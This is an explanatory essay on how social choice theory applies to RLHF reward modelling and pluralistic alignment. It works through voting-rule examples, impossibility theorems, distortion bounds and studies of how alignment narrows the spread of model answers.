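# Social choice theory and pluralistic alignment as ways to combine public input into AI behaviour

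## How human feedback shapes a model, and the case for treating it as a vote

A large language model learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Prediction alone does not make a dependable assistant, so developers train the model further on people's judgements of its answers. These people, called annotators, often disagree. For example, one might prefer a blunt reply to a question about abortion while another prefers a cautious one, but the finished model still has to reply. Every such training method therefore contains an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one collective ranking, score or choice. Developers may have chosen the rule deliberately or never noticed it.

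Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for combining individual preferences into a collective decision, with elections and committees as its standard examples. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) argues that AI developers should adopt the field's methods. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024), a companion proposal from the same conference, sets out ways for a model to reflect many sets of values instead of an average of them.

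### From comparisons to behaviour

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as still the dominant training method. RLHF has three steps, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, an early assistant model, in 2022.

First, people compare responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt by preference. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The comparison dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

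Next, developers fit a reward model, a learned function that gives any response a single score meant to predict what people prefer. Fitting it requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, on which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Writing r(y) for the score of response y to a given prompt:

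P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. Each comparison carries a penalty of log(1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The penalty is close to zero when the chosen response is far ahead and grows the further it falls behind.

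In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, because the reward model is only an estimate of what people like and optimising too hard against it exploits its errors. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained this way, to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Direct preference optimisation, an increasingly popular variant, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

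Fitting the reward model discards disagreement among annotators. The formula gives each response one score, the same for everybody, and treats whatever the scores do not explain as chance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as treating conflicting preferences as noise around a single truth. Suppose 60 per cent of comparisons favour y over y′. Every annotator might find the pair close and pick y six times in ten, or 60 per cent of annotators might always pick y, on principle, and the other 40 per cent never. The data look identical in both cases, so the reward model gives y the same lead of about 0.4 points.

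Reinforcement learning can then turn that small lead into a near-certain choice. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the trained model's odds of writing y rather than y′ are its starting odds multiplied by e^(β × lead), where β measures how strongly training favours reward. If the starting odds are even, the model picks y over y′ 60 per cent of the time when β is 1, matching the annotators, and about 98 per cent of the time when β is 10.

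The InstructGPT team knew about these problems. Their contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, and to save money the team had most comparisons labelled by a single contractor, so most of the disagreement does not appear in the data. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that no system could be "aligned to everyone's preferences at once", and that the average preference may be the wrong target for text that mainly affects a minority. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers who collect several labels for one pair keep only the majority's choice.

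Constitutional training, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed at Anthropic and described in *Constitutional AI*, starts from a written list of principles, the constitution. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using those principles, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. An AI model then judges pairs of answers against the same principles, and its choices replace human comparisons in training a reward model. This moves the disagreement from comparing answers to writing the list. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they called "a fairly ad hoc" way and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the job. Anthropic later attempted this with members of the public in a project called Collective Constitutional AI.

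### Twenty-three voters, three winners

If annotators disagree, it may seem that a developer need only count heads. An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows why counting is not enough. Read it as 23 annotators ranking three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
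| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives a response two points for each voter who ranks it first and one point for each who ranks it second. A has eight first places and four second places, for 20 points. B has nine first places and six second places, for 24. C has only six first places, but 13 voters rank it second, so it wins with 25.

Instant runoff eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of those votes to the voter's next choice. C won under Borda, but it has the fewest first-place votes and finishes last here. Four of its six supporters prefer A and two prefer B, so A beats B by 12 to 11.

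Ranked pairs compares the responses two at a time. Here A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. This is a majority cycle, so whichever response the developer picks, most annotators prefer a particular other one. Ranked pairs accepts the majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that contradicts those already accepted. It accepts C over A and B over C, skips A over B, and elects B.

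So the same 23 people, with the same preferences, choose C, A or B depending on the rule. All three rules treat the voters equally and have respectable defenders. A developer who trains a reward model on these annotators will get one of the three answers. Standard reward training behaves much like Borda under idealised conditions.

### How much Arrow's theorem forbids

One might hope that theory could at least single out the best rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow dashed that hope in 1951, in the result that founded the modern subject. Arrow asked for a social welfare function, a rule that combines individual rankings into a collective one, and laid down conditions that look modest:

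- The rule must give an answer for every possible set of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking must be complete and transitive, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B (unanimity).
- The collective order of A and B must depend only on how individuals order A and B, whatever they think of C (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

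With more than two options, the only rules that meet all of these are dictatorships, in which the same person's preferences always prevail. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out that this problem doesn't arise with exactly two options, where simple majority voting has its own characterisation theorem. Annotators in RLHF usually compare two responses at a time, which is the easy case, but the reward model has to put all the responses on one scale.

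Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF. Even if a developer recruits annotators who perfectly represent the users and wants to treat them all equally, any rule for combining their rankings that satisfies the theorem's other conditions gives one annotator all the power. Mishra concluded that no unique voting rule exists for aligning AI democratically, even for working out what the majority prefers. For policy, Mishra argued that companies should publish the voting rule they use, and should build models for particular groups of users instead of pursuing universal alignment.

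The recommendation to build narrower models rests mainly on Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can respect unanimity for every set of preferences while also giving at least two people the final say over some private matter each. Mishra illustrates it with three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. The illustration does not work as written. One annotator ranks "complicated" first, then "fascist", then "not fascist"; the other ranks "not fascist" first, then "complicated", then "fascist". Giving each the final say over one pair puts "not fascist" on top, which contradicts no unanimous preference. The conflict would arise if the second annotator's order were "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated", because both annotators would then prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", while the pairs they decide would together rank "not fascist"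 higher. The theorem is sound, but the conflict requires a rather particular pattern of preferences, and Mishra gives no evidence on how often annotators have one.

Arrow's theorem is the more general worry. The standard answer among social choice theorists, which Conitzer and colleagues repeat, is to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. With the 23 voters, Borda ranks C above B, but if A is taken off the ballot, B beats C by 13 to 10. The collective order of two responses therefore depends on whether a third is present. This is a more serious flaw when the developer decides which responses annotators see, because that choice can affect the ranking. But it is much less serious than dictatorship, and accepting it makes dozens of usable rules available. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, teaches a weakened version of the independence condition that Borda does satisfy. It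 also covers a solution that depends on the structure of people's preferences. If the options lie along a line, say from most to least cautious, and every person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite, majority cycles cannot occur.

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue that well-known theorems about elections do not immediately apply to RLHF because the two settings differ. An election has a short list of candidates, and everyone may vote on all of them, whereas a reward model is trained on a few comparisons from a few people and must score responses that no annotator has read.

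Arrow's theorem is a poor reason to give up on democratic RLHF, just as it is a poor reason to abolish parliaments. Mishra's call for openness is more convincing than the rest of the argument. If many voting rules are defensible and they elect different winners, people affected by a model have an interest in knowing which rule its developer used.

### What Conitzer and colleagues propose

The 2024 paper grew out of a workshop, *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2023*, which three of its authors organised at Berkeley in December 2023. Much of the paper is a list of questions that developers answer anyway, usually without thinking of them as questions about voting.

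One question is who gives the feedback. Nobody can ask everyone a model affects, so Conitzer and colleagues point to methods for choosing representative citizens' assemblies, or to letting people elect or appoint delegates. Another question is what form the feedback takes. It should be natural for people to give, reveal something about their values, and be usable in training. Open-ended comments are natural and informative but hard to train on. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically would be natural and usable, but it would reveal nothing about their values.

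The options people choose between could be responses to a single prompt, as now, or probability distributions over responses, so that a model asked about a controversy would not always give the same answer. Finally, people may not all need to share one model. Countries, for example, could each train a system on their own citizens' feedback. But several AIs with competing goals may come into conflict, and a national government may need one system for all its citizens. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) has since extended this kind of inquiry to earlier decisions, such as which data to collect and whether to build a system at all.

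Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled approach to produce a fairer system, more accurate feedback on factual questions, and broader public buy-in. They argue for these benefits briefly and do not measure them. Accuracy has the strongest theoretical support. If three people judge a factual question independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. The gain shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes, and the argument does not apply to questions without a right answer.

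Fairness and buy-in depend on having a reason why these particular annotators should have a say, and no aggregation rule can supply one. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators: they may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold the authority to make decisions that bind the developer. InstructGPT's annotators had the first role. Its researchers wrote the instructions, settled hard cases in a chat room, and screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. It is reasonable to treat disagreement from such annotators as noise, because their job is to apply the researchers' view and a departure from it is an error rather than a vote to be counted.

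*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) bases the case for social choice on the premise that disagreement is irreducible. On Coyne's account, whether this holds depends on what the developer hired people to do. To claim authority for its annotators, a company would have to recruit them as a random or representative sample and agree in advance not to overrule them. Changing the formula for combining judgments while keeping the same 40 contractors would make the procedure more explicit, but it is hard to see why it would make the result fairer to the public.

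### Putting a vote into training

The designs in the paper are sketches. It is a research agenda and reports no tests of any of them.

The simplest design adds a jury to RLHF. Ordinarily, one annotator ranks the responses to a prompt, and the reward model learns directly from that ranking. With a jury, several people rank the same responses, a social welfare function merges their rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. If the jury were the 23 voters above, the reward model would learn C, B, A under Borda and B, C, A under ranked pairs. The advantage is that the rule for merging rankings is explicit and somebody has to choose it. The obvious obstacle is money, since OpenAI mostly paid for one opinion per comparison. A merged ranking also records only the order of the responses, so the reward model can't distinguish a response that won by one vote from one that everybody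 preferred.

In a more ambitious design, developers train a model to predict the rating a person would give, based on a prompt, a response and a description of that person. They then draw up a large set of descriptions that matches the affected population, predict a rating for each, and combine the ratings into a reward using a social welfare function that takes numerical inputs. An unbalanced pool of annotators matters less here because the simulated population can have a different make-up, but the predictions will be poor for kinds of people who are rare in the pool.

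The choice of function can change which response is preferred. Suppose three people would rate one response 9, 9 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 6. Averaging favours the divisive first response, by 6.7 to 6, while a function that counts only the lowest rating favours the bland second one, by 6 to 2. Using ratings also avoids Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings, but most ways of combining ratings assume that one person's 6 means the same as another's.

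Conitzer and colleagues also consider doing without a reward. The predicted ratings can serve as ballots in a simulated election among candidate responses, and developers then train the language model directly to imitate the winners. The election could also return several winners, which the model would present as a short list of typical answers. In the most radical version, the system holds an election each time a user asks something. It generates a batch of candidate responses, simulates the votes of a representative population, and returns the winner. Ten candidates and a hundred simulated voters would require a thousand predicted ratings for every reply. All these schemes depend on how well a model can predict the views of people who were never consulted, an empirical question the paper leaves open.

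Conitzer and colleagues suggest that one could regard the principles in constitutional training as the voters, each with its own ranking of the possible responses. They also describe a hybrid in which annotators rank responses and justify the ranking by saying how well each response satisfies every principle on a fixed list. The system learns to rate responses on each principle separately, and then to combine those ratings into an overall judgment. This would make it easier to see why a response won.

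When evaluators judge an answer in parts, their majority judgements can contradict each other. The paper gives an example with three evaluators who agree that a model should give an answer only if it is both safe and helpful. The first thinks a certain answer is safe but unhelpful, the second thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and the third thinks it is both safe and helpful. A majority finds the answer safe and a majority finds it helpful, yet a majority would withhold it. One common remedy is to allow only consistent outcomes and choose the one closest to what the evaluators reported. Here that leaves a three-way tie, because giving the answer as safe and helpful, withholding it as safe but unhelpful, and withholding it as helpful but unsafe each override four of the nine individual judgements.

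## What proofs show about combining conflicting feedback

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a reward model fitted to comparisons made by people who disagree ranks responses by their Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments and credit Anderson and colleagues (2009) with the general result.

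### Why reward training amounts to a Borda count

The theorem applies to an ideal case in which annotators supply unlimited comparisons of randomly paired responses and training can give each response any score, regardless of the other responses' scores.

At the best-fitting scores, a small change to any one score cannot reduce the total penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives, for every response y:

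average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

The left side is how often the fitted model predicts that y will beat a randomly chosen opponent. The right side is how often y actually does, which is its Borda count, rescaled. The left side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with it, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

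*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequences with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so training scores red highest. Yet three of the five rank blue first, so blue is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others head to head.

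Solving the equations for this example gives scores of about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. The fitted model predicts that people will choose red over blue 58 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent prefer it. It also predicts that they will choose red over green 82 per cent of the time, although everybody prefers red. These errors cancel out in red's average win rate, and the fit only has to match the averages.

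Red could be the right answer, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. Critics complain that this helps bland options, but a developer might well want a widely acceptable answer to a contested question.

The result also depends on how the developer handles the labels. If several people label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, training follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Blue wins both of its contests and comes first. According to Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) concluded that RLHF also respects majorities and selects a Condorcet winner if a single annotator labels each comparison.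 This is probably because one label per pair leaves no split votes to average, so counting points and counting contests give the same result. The case is realistic, since most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single label. But the majority on each pair is then just one person's choice, which may differ from the group's. If one of the five people, drawn at random, compares red with blue, there is a 40 per cent chance that the label favours red.

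### Paraphrases can change the winner

Red wins only because green is an option. All five people rank green directly below red, which makes the two colours clones in voting theory. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Adding green gives red a point from all five people and blue a point from only three, which puts red ahead. If annotators compare randomly drawn colours, red comes first when green makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and blue comes first when green makes up less.

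Language models constantly produce paraphrases, whereas elections rarely have many near-identical candidates. Procaccia and colleagues, in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), therefore require that adding a near-copy of a response should barely change the existing scores, and they proved that standard training fails this test. For example, C beat B by 25 Borda points to 24 among the 23 voters in the previous section. If a paraphrase of B is added and the voters split evenly between the two versions, each version beats C by 35.5 points to 35.

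Their remedy gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones. It treats all possible responses as points in a space and assigns each point to the nearest response that annotators compared. A response's weight is its share of the space, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. If A, B and C each have a third of the space, adding a paraphrase of B splits B's third between the two, and C wins again.

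The guarantee holds only if preferences change smoothly with distance, so that people are almost evenly split between near-copies. The colour example violates this condition because everybody prefers red to green. If red and green each have a quarter of the weight and blue has half, red still comes out slightly ahead.

The remedy also requires someone to choose a measure of distance between responses. Two refusals might be worded almost identically, except that only one includes the number of a crisis line. A measure based on wording would treat them as copies and reduce the weight of both. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the method replaces the problem of detecting duplicates with the problem of deciding which responses count as close.

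### Failures of unanimity

If every annotator prefers one response to another, Borda always ranks the preferred response higher. Real reward models lose this guarantee because they cannot score each response separately. They calculate every score from features of the text with one shared set of parameters, which also lets them score responses that no annotator has read.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest kind of reward model, in which a fixed list of numbers describes each response and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. They proved that training with the Bradley–Terry penalty, or any of a wide family of similar ones, can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. It can also fail to produce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when some choice of weights would. They also designed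 a rule that avoids both failures, but it builds a ranking from majority votes between pairs of responses instead of minimising a penalty, so developers would have to change existing training code to use it.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one annotator, given here with numbers filled in. Two features describe each response, and the annotator gives them weights of 0.1 and 1. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01), so the annotator values them at 0.1, 0 and 0.009, and prefers c to b. Suppose that training can choose only weights of a limited overall size. In two of the three comparisons, a differs from its rival by about a full unit on the first feature, and predicting those two confidently reduces the penalty far more than anything else. Training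 therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, where c is slightly worse than b, and ranks b above c. The example assumes the size limit, but disagreement among several annotators has a similar effect, because large weights then make some predictions confidently wrong.

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Changing the data is more promising. For linear rewards, they recover unanimity in an idealised setting where the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and have the same length. The guarantee then also covers unseen pairs, although the model can still go against a consistent majority. Hollender and Kraiczy think these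 results matter most for constitutional training, with each principle treated as a voter, because three principles often favour the same response, while hundreds of annotators seldom all do. A response that is less helpful and more toxic than another should not get the higher reward.

These theorems prove that failures can occur, but not that they are common or serious. In both Ge and colleagues' proof and the polynomial case, the misordered responses are almost identical. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* suggests requiring unanimity only when everyone's preference exceeds some margin, because very small differences in reward may not matter. Preferences between near-copies would generally fall below any sensible margin. A proof that training could misorder two clearly different responses by a wide margin would be much more worrying.

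### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary company that trains a chatbot to help school students with college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

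Suppose that 80 per cent of users are richer and each lose 1 point of satisfaction from seeing the information, while the other 20 per cent each gain 10. Showing it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points but loses the vote by four to one. Borda and simple majority voting both give this result because the comparisons record which option each person prefers, but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from such data, however much of it there is.

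They also find that standard training does recover that ranking when, roughly, people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every response. This might hold for questions of style, but it clearly fails for the Pell Grant, where the information matters enormously to one group. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and they do not conclude that stronger preferences should always count for more.

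Collecting only one comparison from each person hides even more information. Suppose one response is worth 2 points to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants to protect the worse-off half should choose the first. Each response wins half the comparisons. The result would be the same if the two responses' values were swapped, or if nobody cared which one they got, so the developer cannot tell from the data which to choose.

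Asking the same person again can help show how strongly they feel, because someone who is indifferent will often change their answer, while someone with a strong preference will usually repeat it. According to Halpern and colleagues, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. The time people take to answer can also reveal how strongly they feel.

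### How much satisfaction a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far an alignment method can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of that best average to the average the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average, and a distortion of 5 means it can achieve as little as a fifth of it.

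In their model, each person's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1, and people choose between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on their own satisfaction. The parameter η sets how reliably they pick the response that satisfies them more. Someone who rates one response 1 and another 0 picks the worse one 27 per cent of the time when η is 1, and almost never when η is 10.

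The problem gets harder as people's choices get sharper, because there is less hesitation to show how much they care. Suppose η is 10 and slightly under 5 per cent of people rate one special response 1 and all others 0. Everybody else rates the special response 0 and all the others 0.01. The minority nearly always votes for the special response, and the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. No method can identify the special response from these votes, even though it gives about five times as much average satisfaction as any other. Gölz and colleagues used this construction to prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2 when η is large.

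RLHF does worse. Without the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about η for large η and at most on the order of η². Adding the penalty can make the distortion exponential in η. This happens when annotators mostly compare responses that the starting model rarely writes. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but inaccurately scores the responses the trained model will choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the distortion can be exponential when annotators compare typical outputs of the starting model.

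Nash learning from human feedback achieves the optimal η/2, with or without the penalty. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, rather than to give each response a single score. They then train the language model against a rival that is trained to produce responses people prefer to the language model's. Training aims for an equilibrium in which no rival would win more than half the comparisons. For a single prompt without the penalty, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority support. The η/2 guarantee follows because the trained model must at least tie with every permitted rival, including the one that would satisfy people most on average.

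In the example with five people and three colours, the maximal lottery always picks blue. In the example with 23 voters, whose majority preferences form a cycle, it picks A 27 per cent of the time, B 64 per cent, and C, the Borda winner, 9 per cent.

But a lottery does not always give minorities a share. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if 51 per cent of people prefer one of two responses, fully optimised RLHF and Nash learning will both always give that response. Nash learning mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that as the number of responses grows, cycles become almost certain and Condorcet winners become rare. But their proof assumes that people's rankings come from a particular random model, and does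 not measure how often real annotators produce cycles. Cycles may be uncommon if people judge answers mainly by how cautious the answers are.

A method can also do well on average while serving one group badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extended the optimal guarantee to many groups at once, even when the groups overlap. Their method still needs only one comparison per person, but the developer must list the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. The model can then give different users different answers.

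The experiments also suggest that typical losses are well below the worst case. They simulated comparisons from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. With η at 4, the theoretical upper bound on distortion in each group is about 2.07. The groupwise method's average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.09, and ordinary Nash learning's was 1.27. When people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee, the figures were 1.08 and 1.28. Picking a coffee at random scored 1.12, which was better for the worst-served group than ordinary Nash learning. The stakes in this test were low, since getting a disliked coffee harms a person much less than missing out on a grant. Even so, the theoretical bounds poorly predict how much satisfaction a given system will lose.

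### Annotators who misreport

So far the annotators have been honest, but under Borda some of them can gain by lying. If two of blue's three supporters falsely rank red, blue's closest rival, below green, red falls to 5 points, green rises to 4 and blue wins with 6.

Averages of ratings have the same weakness. Suppose three people are choosing how cautious a model should be on a ten-point scale, and their honest answers are 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5. If the first person says 0 instead, the average drops to 4, closer to what that person wants. The median is 6 either way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that uses medians to make lying nearly pointless. The paper also proves that nobody gains by lying if the developer picks one participant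 at random and follows that person's preferences, or holds a separate vote on each decision the model will face.

The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far the first person's answer is from the others, but it ignores that distance even when it is sincere. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example would fare no better under it. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting a less pressing concern in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many possible responses and the outcome is a scoring rule instead of a single winner. Paid contractors also have little reason to lie about which summary they prefer, but an advocacy group that a company invites to help shape its model's answers on abortion would have much more reason to lie.

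## Pluralistic models: the definitions and the training experiments

The voting rules in the previous section turn disagreement into one response or a lottery over responses. A model could instead describe the disagreement, take whichever side the user requests, or vary its answers as a population would. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls these Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, respectively.

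### One question, three kinds of pluralism

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50 per cent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want one with exemptions, and 20 per cent want no change.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Here the window is the set of all reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A single response can meet the definition by including every reasonable answer.

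Someone has to decide which answers fall within the Overton window, and deciding badly produces false balance, such as treating a fringe claim about vaccines as one side of an open debate. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but concede that language models struggle to do this.

A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it works out what that priority implies for car-free streets. The risk is stereotyping, because a broad label such as "conservative" can hide differences among the views of the people it covers. Someone must also decide which perspectives to permit. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, found that most of the models they tested could not or would not argue for authoritarian positions, whether left-wing or right-wing.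 More surprisingly, the same was true of positions that were economically right-wing and socially liberal.

A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If many users asked about the streets, half would hear the case for broad expansion and a fifth would hear the case for no change. Such a model is useful for piloting a survey, but it is unclear which population a general-purpose assistant should match. The model would also repeat harmful views in proportion to their popularity, and for many open-ended questions nobody knows how common each answer is.

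A model can also match the views of the whole population while being seriously wrong about groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large group favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' views still matches the overall 50–50 split.

A single model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions. On the car-free streets question, every answer from an Overton-pluralistic model includes the case for no change, while a distributional model gives that case alone in one answer out of five. A steered model leaves out positions that don't fit its instructions. Sorensen and colleagues therefore treat the definitions as suited to different uses. This seems right, since a resident deciding how to vote needs to hear all three positions and a pollster needs the percentages.

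### Scoring a model with a jury

Sorensen and colleagues also describe three kinds of benchmark. A multi-objective benchmark scores goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so that an average doesn't hide the trade-off between them. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can adjust to different weightings of those goals. A jury-pluralistic benchmark models each juror's rating of a response and combines the ratings with an explicit social welfare function, much as Conitzer and colleagues propose for training.

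One family of welfare functions covers a range of attitudes to inequality. For n jurors with ratings j₁ to jₙ:

w = ((j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. It is undefined when α is 1, so the geometric mean takes its place. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the least satisfied juror's rating.

Suppose two jurors rate one response 9 and 1, and another 4 and 4. The first response has the higher average (5 to 4) but the lower geometric mean (3 to 4) and the lower minimum (1 to 4). The two responses tie when α is 0.5. The choice of α is a moral judgement about how much one juror's enthusiasm can make up for another's dislike, and it cannot be derived from the ratings.

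The average also depends on how each juror uses the scale. If the second juror held the same opinions but gave ratings twice as high, the first response would get 9 and 2 and the second response 4 and 8, so the second response would have the higher average too, 6 to 5.5. The second response has the higher geometric mean either way, because doubling one juror's ratings multiplies both responses' geometric means by the same amount.

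### Does alignment narrow the range of answers?

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that standard alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting each continuation about as often as it occurs in the text, which includes many people's opinions. Training on preferences doesn't reward matching these frequencies, and as described in the previous section, a model fully optimised with RLHF can give the majority's choice every time.

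They tested this by putting multiple-choice questions to models before and after alignment, and comparing the models' answer probabilities with the proportions of people who gave each answer. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance. If p and q are the two sets of proportions and m is their average, the distance is:

√(½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m))

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when they have no answers in common. A model that always recommended a broad expansion of car-free streets would be 0.56 away from the residents in the example above.

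The 2024 results included these distances, for questions from international opinion surveys and for a 120-question personality test:

| Model | US opinion, before | US opinion, after | Personality, before | Personality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Alignment moved nearly every model away from the human answers. GPT-3 on the personality test was the exception, but Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that the two GPT-3 versions available to them were the same model before and after alignment. Even the unaligned models were not close to public opinion. Japanese respondents, at a distance of 0.26, matched American opinion better than any model did.

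Multiple-choice tests give a model no credit for explaining that people disagree, so Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, looked at free-form answers. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after alignment, collecting five answers to each of 434 contested yes-or-no questions, and had GPT-4 classify each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The unaligned model mostly gave one side, while the aligned model gave both sides much more often. The aligned model's five answers to a question also resembled one another more closely and were longer, averaging 412 words instead of 37.

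On this evidence, alignment moved some of the variety from between answers to within each answer, reducing distributional pluralism and increasing Overton pluralism. Lake and colleagues used 50 open-ended questions to check what the aligned model left out, and found that the missing material was mostly unhelpful. But GPT-4 judged the helpfulness, so the check would miss the loss of an unpopular opinion if GPT-4 undervalued it. Giving both sides is also not always an improvement, for example on the question of whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, which is one of the 434 questions.

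A later study, *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), covers several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Some models came close to covering the range of perspectives, but rarer perspectives remained disproportionately under-represented.

Newer models show the same drift away from human answer frequencies. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families on seven datasets, most of which record human responses. The aligned version matched the target distribution less well than the pretrained one in 20 of 21 comparisons.

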